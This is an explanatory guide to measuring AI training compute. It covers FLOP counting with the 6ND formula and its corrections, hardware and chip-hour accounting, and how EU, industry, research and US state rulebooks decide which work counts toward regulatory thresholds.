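# How to account for the compute and hardware used in distributed AI training

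## What a training-compute figure measures

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence model. Developers, researchers and regulators usually quote it as a single number of operations. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, it is about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The arithmetic runs on specialised processors, often thousands of them for weeks or months, and the same number of operations can use very different amounts of hardware. Accounting for a training run therefore requires separate counts of the operations and the machines.

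### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called its architecture. Training uses data to adjust the parameters so that the model's predictions improve. The data consist of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and large models train on trillions of them.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open guide to training on many processors, breaks training into three repeating steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of tokens layer by layer to produce predictions. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to calculate a gradient for each parameter, which is how much a small change in that parameter would change the error. The optimizer step uses the gradients to update the parameters. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward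 pass because each layer needs gradients for both its parameters and its inputs. The optimizer step adds little arithmetic when batches are large.

Nearly all the computation in training is multiplication and addition. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. A multiplication followed by an addition is 2 FLOP, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts the pair as one, which halves the total.

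FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed at which hardware performs it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which can reach 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse because many papers write "FLOPs" for the quantity and "FLOPS" for the speed.

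### The phases of training

In pretraining, developers first train the model on a huge and varied body of data, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on datasets chosen for a particular domain, from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The rewards may come from human preferences or, in areas such as maths and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

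In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Generation needs only forward passes, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimates that generating a token takes a third of the compute needed to train on one. Some of the hardware used in this phase may never update the model. *Thomson* (2026), for example, reserved 32 Nvidia B200 chips throughout each reinforcement-learning stage to run a language model that graded answers.

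Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is material that a model generates. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. With both methods, some of the computation behind a model happens outside its own training run. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project that used 16,044 chip-hours to create a synthetic training corpus (one chip-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, busy or idle). Producing the final corpus took 6,144.6 chip-hours, and exploratory development took the rest.

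The balance between pretraining and post-training compute has shifted quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute. The highest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%, and they recommended leaving fine-tuning out of regulatory counts. In February 2026, the coding-software company Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training had taken more compute than pretraining the base model. A figure that covered only pretraining would therefore leave out more than half of that model's training compute.

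### Why one chip is not enough

The first obstacle to training a large model on a single chip is time. An Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100, peaks near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running constantly at that speed, one H100 would take about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s.

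Memory is the other obstacle, and it becomes one at much smaller model sizes. During training, the chips must hold the training state, which consists of the weights, the gradients and the extra values that the optimizer keeps for each parameter. Hugging Face puts the training state of a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,120 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the training state alone would fill 14 of them, leaving no room for the activations, which are the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass.

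Engineers have several ways of dividing the work, and large runs combine them.

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and a different share of the batch. The replicas average their gradients before the optimizer step, so they stay identical.
- Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside a single layer. The chips have to exchange partial results several times per layer, so engineers usually keep this kind of splitting within one server, where the connections are fastest.
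- Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different chips, which pass activations down the line. Chips sit idle while they wait for work from their neighbours.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, and the tokens travel to them.
- Context parallelism cuts a long text into pieces and gives each chip one piece. The chips must still exchange data wherever the model relates tokens in one piece to tokens in another.

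Sharding removes some of the duplication in data parallelism. Each replica would otherwise store the same training state, so eight replicas would use eight times the memory of one. Sharding has each chip store only a slice of that state and fetch the rest from other chips when needed. This saves memory but, in its fullest form, adds communication.

### Three quantities under one name

People use "compute" loosely for at least three different things. They all describe the same run, but they can move independently.

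Model operations are the operations that the architecture and the data require, however engineers arrange the hardware. The count is the same whether the model is split over 16 chips or 16,000. Most published training-compute figures are meant to report this count, often using a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

Executed operations are all the calculations the chips perform. They normally exceed model operations, mainly because of activation recomputation. To save memory, the chips discard some activations during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Hugging Face notes that most training software now does this for at least part of the model's attention calculation. Parallelism can also add repeated work. In plain data parallelism, every replica performs the same optimizer step, and expert parallelism without data parallelism would make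 chips repeat identical work in all the layers that have no experts.

Hardware occupied means the chips a run reserves, the hours it reserves them for and the memory they provide. Those hours include time a chip spends waiting for data, another chip or a repair. Converting chip-hours into operations requires knowing the type of chip and how fully the run used it, and utilization varies even within one project. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained on A100s, reports that pretraining ran at 21% of the chips' peak speed, a later long-context phase at 14% and mid-training at 8%. Mid-training used about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining but, because of its lower utilization, performed about 2% as many operations.

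Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between the number of operations and the chip time used. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main reinforcement-learning stage of the larger model spent about 87% of its time generating text. Answers averaged roughly 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and these long answers took up most of the clock time. A count of operations would include the extra tokens but not the time that chips spent waiting for them.

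In an invented example, two teams train the same 6-billion-parameter model on the same trillion tokens. The model operations total 3.6 × 10²² FLOP in each case. Both teams use chips with 80 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Run A uses 128 chips. Memory is limited, so the team recomputes all the activations, which amounts to a second forward pass and adds a third to the arithmetic. Run B uses 2,048 chips and has enough memory to avoid recomputation, but its chips spend much more of their time waiting for one another.

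| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 128 | 2,048 |
| Model operations (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²² |
| Executed operations (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²² |
| Model operations per second, per chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Elapsed time | 195 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Chip-hours | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Total chip memory | 10 terabytes | 164 terabytes |

Run B executes a quarter fewer operations than run A but uses 60% more chip-hours, in exchange for finishing in under a day instead of eight. The two runs have the same number of model operations, so that figure doesn't distinguish them. Ranking them by executed operations would wrongly suggest that run A used more chip-hours.

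The slowdown per chip is realistic. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of H100s. From 128 to 2,048 chips, each chip's work per second fell by 37%, because chips spent more time waiting for communication that no longer overlapped with calculation. Power draw per chip fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts. At those rates, run A's chips would use about 16 megawatt-hours of electricity and run B's about 25.

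### Who uses the figure, and for what

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and Erben and colleagues add that developers can estimate the number before training starts and outsiders can in principle check it. Few defenders of the measure propose using it for more than initial screening. Heim and Koessler want it as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats it in its *Issue Brief* as a stand-in until direct measures of capability mature. For this purpose, Runs A and B should get the same number, since they produce the same model.

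Researchers want to compare models and follow trends, such as the four- to five-fold yearly growth in training compute that Erben and colleagues cite. Here too it helps that the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Epoch AI points out that twenty GPU-days now represent far more arithmetic than they did a decade ago, so measuring in chip-hours would badly understate the growth.

Developers can use a FLOP count to plan how much arithmetic a training run will need, but they have to add assumptions about speed and waiting to work out how many chips to reserve, for how long and at what price. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made that conversion from outside for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They used the chips' peak speed, a range of rental prices and a range of utilization rates. The utilization rates were lower for reinforcement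 learning than for pretraining, so the same operation took more chip time in reinforcement learning. They also found that final training runs made up only 22.6% of research-and-development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. A budget based only on the final run's operations would therefore leave out most of the spending.

The FLOP count was not designed to describe hardware, and whether its omissions matter depends on what the reader wants to know. Even when the count is used for regulation, sources disagree about whether it should include recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable, and the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) let developers leave it out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding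 recomputation, along with discarded versions of a model, would let developers keep substantial parts of their work out of oversight. In run A, recomputation accounts for 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which belongs in a record of how the developer used its chips but does not help estimate what the model can do.

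## Choosing which work the figure covers

Before counting operations, a developer has to decide which work to include. Training the final model always counts. The difficult cases are training data generated by other models, teacher models that the final model learned to imitate, versions that the team abandoned, and tests that the team ran during development. The rules for these cases differ so much that one model can have two defensible figures, one several hundred times the other.

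### Five rulebooks

The rules with the most legal weight are the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them. Their annex defines training compute in two ways. Developers use cumulative training compute to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, which is the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. This figure generally covers all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer that generates its own training data would include the compute for that in the cumulative figure but could leave it out of the narrower one.

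The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes changes to matters such as deadlines for high-risk systems and the watermarking of AI-generated content, but not to how compute is counted.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* is a short list of principles for developers. It focuses on the operations that shaped the final model and does not discuss synthetic data or distillation. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed a more general test for the EU. The Commission's guidelines differ from this test on several points.

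Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier take the broadest view in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count everything a developer spends upstream of the finished system, except for openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the rules for a research database. Each model's total includes pretraining and any pretrained base model used as a component, and a separate column records fine-tuning.

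The table compares the five. Where a rulebook doesn't name an activity but its general rule settles whether it counts, the entry follows that rule. A dash means the rulebook leaves the question open.

| Activity | European Commission (cumulative) | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the final model | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts; separate column for fine-tuning |
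| Generating samples for reinforcement learning | Counts | – | Counts | Counts | – |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | – | Excluded if reusable | Counts | – |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | – | Excluded if reusable | Excluded if free and already available | – |
| Training a distillation teacher | Excluded | – | Excluded | Counts, unless openly available | – |
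| Training a reward model | Excluded | – | Excluded, unless the two models train each other | Counts, unless openly available | – |
| Training models that go into a merged model | Counts | Counts if the developer trains them further together | Shared base counts once, plus each model's own training | Counts, unless openly available | Pretrained base models count |
| Discarded branches | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Count | – |
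| Exploratory experiments | Excluded | – | Excluded | Count, with grey areas | – |
| Evaluations | Excluded | – | Excluded | Count, unless only for safety | – |
| Safety training | Counts | – | Counts | Excluded if it only reduces risk | – |

### Generated data

Developers often have a model generate far more samples than they use. If a developer keeps the best 10 of 100 samples, the European Commission counts the forward passes for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

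Suppose a model generates 100 samples and then trains once on each of the 10 that are kept. Generating a sample takes 1 unit of compute, and training on one takes 3. The Commission's method gives 100 + 30 = 130 units. Counting generation only for the kept samples would give 10 + 30 = 40, and counting only the training would give 30.

The Commission applies this rule only to synthetic data that the public cannot access, because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. As worded, this exclusion of public data also covers a corpus that a developer generated and published itself. Casper and colleagues exempt free, openly available resources too, but they suggest still counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a partly developed model and leave its compute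 out of the finished model's total.

Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would therefore exclude the compute used to create a reusable dataset, even if a model generated the whole dataset. They acknowledge that the AI Act supports the opposite view, since one of its recitals (the passages that explain a law's purpose) lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

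Erben and colleagues tried the rule on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, a search procedure used the program's neural network to explore possible continuations, and the results became training examples for the network. The search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10¹¹. A count without the search would omit 99.8% of the arithmetic. They include the search because the examples reflect what the network had learned by that point and would be much less useful for training a different one.

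Their other test case is the preference tuning of Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Preference tuning trains a model to favour answers that people or other models rate more highly. To prepare the data, Ai2 had Tülu and several other models answer a set of prompts, used another model to grade the answers, and paired better answers with worse ones. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated the probability of each answer, as a baseline for the training.

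Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, because these could help train other models. They include the compute for the probabilities, which are useful only for training Tülu, and for the training itself. The included compute comes to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training the original model.

The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. Some of the answers in the Tülu example came from the model itself, as AlphaGo Zero's moves did, yet the authors group them with the reusable data. Reinforcement learning for language models falls in between. The study's annex includes training loops in which a model's outputs determine what it learns from next, but a developer could save those outputs and train another model on them. The Commission's rule is easier to apply here because it depends on whether the data are public.

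Erben and colleagues would also spare developers from tracking small items in detail. A developer would certify that everything it left out came to less than 20% of total training compute, though the regulator could still require it to count a particular technique. The 20% comes from comparing 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's parameters, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of each pair reduces the discrepancy to about 18%, which the authors rounded up. They reasoned that smaller omissions would fall within the measurement error.

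Tülu's preference tuning falls far below that limit, although it raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. A developer that used a total of 10²⁶ FLOP could leave out almost 2 × 10²⁵, about half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The Frontier Model Forum allows only 5%, and intends this for approximations such as ignoring minor layers of the model, not for leaving out whole activities.

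### Teachers and reward models

The rulebooks' figures differ most for distillation. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a 400-billion-parameter teacher on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of private text, and the company trains a 10-billion-parameter student on it. The student's figure depends on how many of the earlier steps it includes.

| What the student's figure includes | FLOP | Rulebook |
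|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10²² | Erben and colleagues |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 8.6 × 10²³ | European Commission (cumulative) |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Casper and colleagues |

The highest figure is about 600 times the lowest. The figure also depends on details of the method. If the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of from finished text, Erben and colleagues would include the teacher's forward passes. If the teacher were another company's openly available model, Casper and colleagues would leave out the compute used to train it.

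Casper and colleagues regard distillation as the most important loophole in narrow counts. A developer could put most of its compute into a teacher model, train a student on the teacher's outputs and report only the student's small total. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That sum excludes the compute spent on DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped to train V3. Casper and colleagues supported the Commission's draft guidelines, released for consultation in April 2025, which counted a teacher's compute. The final guidelines exclude the teacher's training and count only the forward passes that generate private data.

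The main argument against including teachers is that nobody can attribute their compute properly. Erben and colleagues argue that, even with complete records, it would be exceptionally difficult to work out how much a given amount of teacher training improved the data and, through the data, the student. Adding the teacher's whole total to each student's figure avoids that calculation but counts the same work repeatedly. If the invented company trained ten students on the same text, their ten figures would add up to almost ten times the compute the company had used.

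That is a good reason not to present the teacher's compute as the student's. But leaving it out entirely makes the figure a poor guide to what the student can do, because a student may perform much better than other models trained with 6 × 10²² FLOP. Reporting the teacher on a separate line would alert readers to this without requiring anyone to divide up the credit.

New York tried another solution in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version first signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it also covered models distilled from them if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. A regulator could apply the $5 million test without estimating how much the original model had contributed.

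Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, pose a similar problem. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train them. Its list of exclusions doesn't mention the compute used to run them, so the general rule for cumulative compute appears to include it. Erben and colleagues also exclude the compute used to train a frozen reward model, but they count the scoring when it depends on the model in training. They would count both if the two models trained each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and another learns to detect fakes.

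### Merged models

Developers can also build a model from the weights of several others, by averaging them or by using them as a starting point for further training. The European Commission includes the compute used to train all those weights. The Frontier Model Forum does the same if the developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result to integrate them. It would not add the compute for a chatbot to the compute for a separate safety filter, since the two were never trained together.

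Erben and colleagues count shared work only once. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a base model, makes three specialised versions at 10²⁴ FLOP each and merges the three. The merged model's figure is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the base counts once. Adding the full totals of the three versions would count the base three times and give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

They are more lenient when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models, and would count only the largest component. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would contribute 10²⁵ to the combined model's figure, whereas the Commission's rule would give 10²⁶. They reason that combining models mostly draws on abilities the components already have. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit the rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they knew of no evidence that anyone was doing so.

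### Abandoned versions and experiments

Before a final training run, developers train smaller models to test ideas, try different data mixtures and start versions that they later abandon. The Frontier Model Forum excludes abandoned versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare the lessons from such work to insights from earlier research, which also help produce a model without being part of its training.

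The European Commission excludes compute that improved the model only through what people learned from it. Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results are discarded. This exclusion can be hard to separate from the rule about discarded samples. A team that tries five ways of generating data and uses the output of one could describe the other four as failed experiments, which don't count, or as part of the selection process, which does.

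The choice can greatly change the figure for a single dataset. *It's All Training* describes a synthetic-corpus project in which exploratory work took 62% of the chip-hours. If the corpus were private, the Commission's rule would count the hours spent on the final version and could exclude most or all of the exploratory hours.

The shares are larger for whole companies. At the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, total R&D compute spending was roughly four to ten times the cost of final training runs. If operations rose in line with spending, a figure covering all of this work would be roughly four to ten times the figure for final runs. These multiples overstate the compute used for experiments alone, because spending outside final runs also includes work such as generating synthetic data. They also describe companies rather than individual models, and one experiment may inform several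 models.

Casper and colleagues would include discarded versions of a model, again to prevent gaming, though they accept that some research is hard to assign to any one model. Their case is weaker here than for distillation, because a student model learns directly from its teacher's outputs, whereas a discarded version influences the final model only through the people who studied it. Leaving out discarded versions therefore distorts an estimate of the final model's capabilities less. The omission does matter when estimating how much compute a company needs to develop a model, and the three companies' figures suggest that applying one standard multiplier to the final run would be an unreliable way to correct for it.

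### Evaluations and safety training

The European Commission does not count purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If the developer then trains the model on transcripts of those attacks, the red-teaming is no longer purely diagnostic, and the training certainly counts.

Casper and colleagues want to exempt from the count any activity whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to skimp on safety to stay below a threshold. Their examples include testing for national-security risks and training a model to refuse criminal requests. Companies might present ordinary improvements as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that an auditor could check.

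Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions based on a technique's purpose. They argue that safety is often difficult to separate from capability, and that techniques meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable. The Commission's guidelines do not exempt safety training either, so training a model to refuse requests counts like any other parameter update.

For conventional fine-tuning, the disagreement has little effect on the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that all the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of its pretraining compute, and refusal training can only have been part of that. An exemption would matter more for a model with a long reinforcement-learning phase that rewarded safety and performance together, and the developer would have to decide how to divide a large amount of compute between the two.

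### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned versions, and the law has no counterpart to the Commission's list of exclusions. Generating samples during reinforcement learning probably counts, since it is part of the computing for that phase.

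New York has replaced the original RAISE Act with a version closer to California's law. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they will take effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a frontier model under the new text as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and does not mention the earlier clause on distillation. The amended law gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which it could use to clarify what counts toward the threshold. The agency responsible for California's law has no such broad power under it.

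The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill *The Frontier Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition as California, including the reference to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A developer that works in both Europe and the United States may therefore need several totals for one model. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report, which would make this manageable. For each activity, the developer would record its purpose, any open resources it relied on, the compute used and how it was calculated, and would justify any estimates or exemptions. The company in the distillation example would list separately the compute for training the student, generating the teacher's outputs and training the teacher, so a reader could add up the lines that a given rulebook counts.

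## Counting operations from the model and its data

Each line of an itemised report needs its own count of operations. For most language-model training, a developer can calculate one from the size of the model and the amount of text it processes:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The formula needs no measurements from the chips, so a developer can apply it before training begins. It is usually accurate to within about 10%, but using the wrong value for N can make the result 18 times too high.

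### Where the six comes from

Almost all of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying grids of numbers. To process a token, each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by its grids of weights and adds up the products to get its outputs. A tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights and performs six multiplications and four additions. Real layers have thousands of inputs, so they perform almost exactly one addition for every multiplication. Each weight therefore accounts for 2 FLOP per token, and the forward pass through a model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token.

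The backward pass involves two calculations of about the same size. The first finds how the error depends on each layer's inputs, which is used to compute the preceding layer's gradients. It uses every weight in another multiplication and addition for each token, or 2N operations. The second finds how the error depends on each weight. For each token, it takes one multiplication per weight and one addition to combine the result with those from the rest of the batch, which is another 2N. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, and the forward and backward passes together take 6N.

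Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure usually quoted for the model.

### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Comparing tokens with one another uses no weights, so the number of operations it takes depends on the length of the text rather than on N.

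The size of the omission depends on the text's length in tokens, L, and the model's width, d, which is how many numbers represent each token. In a standard design, each layer has about 12d² weights, so its forward pass takes 24d² FLOP per token. Attention adds about 4d FLOP for every earlier token. The average token has L/2 others before it, so attention adds about 2Ld FLOP per token. Attention therefore raises the count by a fraction of 2Ld/(24d²), or L/(12d).

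Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. According to Erben and colleagues, most of its training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000 tokens. At this width, attention adds 4% to the count for the shorter texts and 67% for the longer ones. The overall increase is about 7%, nearly half of it from the longer texts. The corrected count agrees with the more detailed one from Erben and colleagues, 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations.

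Attention doubles the operation count when a text's length in tokens is 12 times the model's width, so *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to compute accounting, is too generous in treating attention as a small correction for all texts shorter than that. The European Commission has a similar test in a footnote to its guidelines, but it wrongly uses the number of parameters instead of the width. It treats a model as large enough for the formula if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens. For a million-token input, any modern language model passes, because it has well above 83,000 parameters. Yet if Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B entirely on million-token texts, the formula would have missed about five-sixths of the arithmetic.

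A developer can avoid these approximations by adding up the operations layer by layer. *Apertus* (2025), a report on the open Swiss language model of the same name, does this with a published script. The script gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version, about 7% more than the formula gives for 15 trillion tokens. It counts attention between every pair of tokens, including attention to later tokens, which language models block. This doubles the attention term. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would raise the attention correction from 7% to about 14%.

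Newer designs make a layer-by-layer count more necessary. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it started training on texts of 4,000 tokens and gradually extended them to a million. The model compresses earlier text and, in some layers, attends only to a selection of the compressed entries. At the longest lengths, the L/12d correction would greatly overstate the operations used for attention, while the basic formula would leave them out. A developer needs to count each stage separately, using its attention method and text length. Software can do this automatically, but Epoch AI found that these tools can be very inaccurate and sometimes skip operations they don't recognise.

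Including the embedding table in N causes the opposite error, overstating the compute. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in this table. The table's entries are parameters, but Epoch AI counts no operations for looking them up. In Llama 3.1 405B, the table holds only about 0.5% of the parameters. In a 1-billion-parameter model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it would hold 26%, and including it would overstate the compute by about a third. Some models reuse the table to produce their output, which does require arithmetic, so for those models the table belongs in N.

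This could affect whether a small model counts as general-purpose under the AI Act. The Commission's indicative threshold for that category is 10²³ FLOP. One of its examples, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, exceeds the threshold by only 30%.

Normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, matters much less to the count. Erben and colleagues leave it out, along with other operations that handle numbers one at a time. These operations take up a larger share of training time than of arithmetic, because chips running them spend most of their time moving data.

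The optimizer step is also negligible in large runs, because it happens once per batch instead of once per token. If an optimizer performs 20 operations per parameter and the batch contains a million tokens, it adds 20 operations to the roughly 6 million per parameter in the forward and backward passes. DeepSeek-V4's largest batches contained 94.4 million tokens. The optimizer step becomes significant when batches are very small. Epoch AI then counts the backward pass and update together as three times the operations of the forward pass, which changes the formula from 6ND to 8ND.

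### Active and total parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips do no arithmetic for the experts that a token skips, so N should be the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token. V4-Pro, the largest version of its successor, activates a smaller share.

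| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| 6ND with active parameters (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6ND with total parameters (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

For DeepSeek-V3, the correct count is a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the incorrect count is six times the threshold. The incorrect count is also physically impossible, because each chip would have had to run at several times its peak speed to finish training in the chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

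The Commission's guidelines make this mistake easy because they define P in the formula 6 × P × D as the total number of parameters. They limit the formula to "some dense large language models", which use all their parameters for every token, so their total and active counts are the same. A reader who overlooks that condition and applies the formula to a mixture-of-experts model will overestimate the compute. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI both specify active parameters. The Commission's more general method, which multiplies the operations in a full pass by the number of passes, also gives the correct result.

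Even with the right N, the formula can't settle whether V4-Pro's training passed 10²⁵ operations. It gives a count 3% below that threshold, and including attention or post-training could easily raise the total above it. DeepSeek also trained an extra module to predict one token further ahead, which would add to the count if the 49 billion active parameters don't include it. A developer with a result this close to a threshold needs the detailed count.

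### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts generation and training separately:

C = 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

If the model trains once on everything it generates, the total is 8N operations per token. Discarding an answer before training saves the 6N per token for training, but not the 2N per token already used to generate it. Training on the same answers twice raises the total to 14N per token, because the model generates them only once.

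Other models may process the answers too. Many methods use a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy of the model, to keep training from changing its behaviour too much. A reference model of the same size adds 2N operations per token. Some methods also train a critic, a model that predicts how well an answer will score. A critic of the same size adds 6N operations per token. A reward model adds its own forward passes, but automatic checks of maths answers take almost no compute. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, all the reward calculations over 150 training steps took 0.003 hours.

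Published counts don't all include the same terms. The table gives five of them, in operations per parameter and token. GRPO and PPO are common reinforcement-learning methods, and only PPO uses a critic. The entry from Erben and colleagues is for the preference tuning of Tülu 405B. The others come from *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) and *Neural Thickets* (2026).

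| Source | Generation | Extra forward pass | Training | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SFT-then-RL* | 2 | – | 6 | – | 8 |
| *Understanding Reasoning* | 2 | 2 (reference model) | 6 | – | 10 |
| *A Model Can Help Itself*, GRPO | 2 | 2 (model before the update) | 6 | – | 10 |
| *Neural Thickets*, GRPO | Not separate | 2 (reference model) | 6 | – | 8 |
| *Neural Thickets*, PPO | Not separate | 2 (reference model) | 6 | 6 | 14 |
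| Erben and colleagues | Excluded | 2 (reference model) | 6 | – | 8 |

A total of 8 can therefore mean different things. *SFT-then-RL* counts generation and has no reference model. *Neural Thickets* counts a reference model but treats generation and the forward pass of training as one operation, although they are usually separate in practice. Erben and colleagues leave out generation because they regard the answers as reusable data. A developer should list the terms it counted along with the total.

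*SFT-then-RL* gives a worked example with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In one of the methods it compares, the model generates seven answers to each problem, averaging about 2,200 tokens each, and trains on them. For each problem, it also trains on one existing expert answer, which averages 4,200 tokens and does not have to be generated.

- The model's own answers: 8 × 7 billion × 7 × 2,200 = 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
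- The expert answer: 6 × 7 billion × 4,200 = 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- The total per problem: 1.04 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

The run processed about 64,000 problems, counting repeats, for a total of 6.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Leaving out generation would lower the total by about a fifth.

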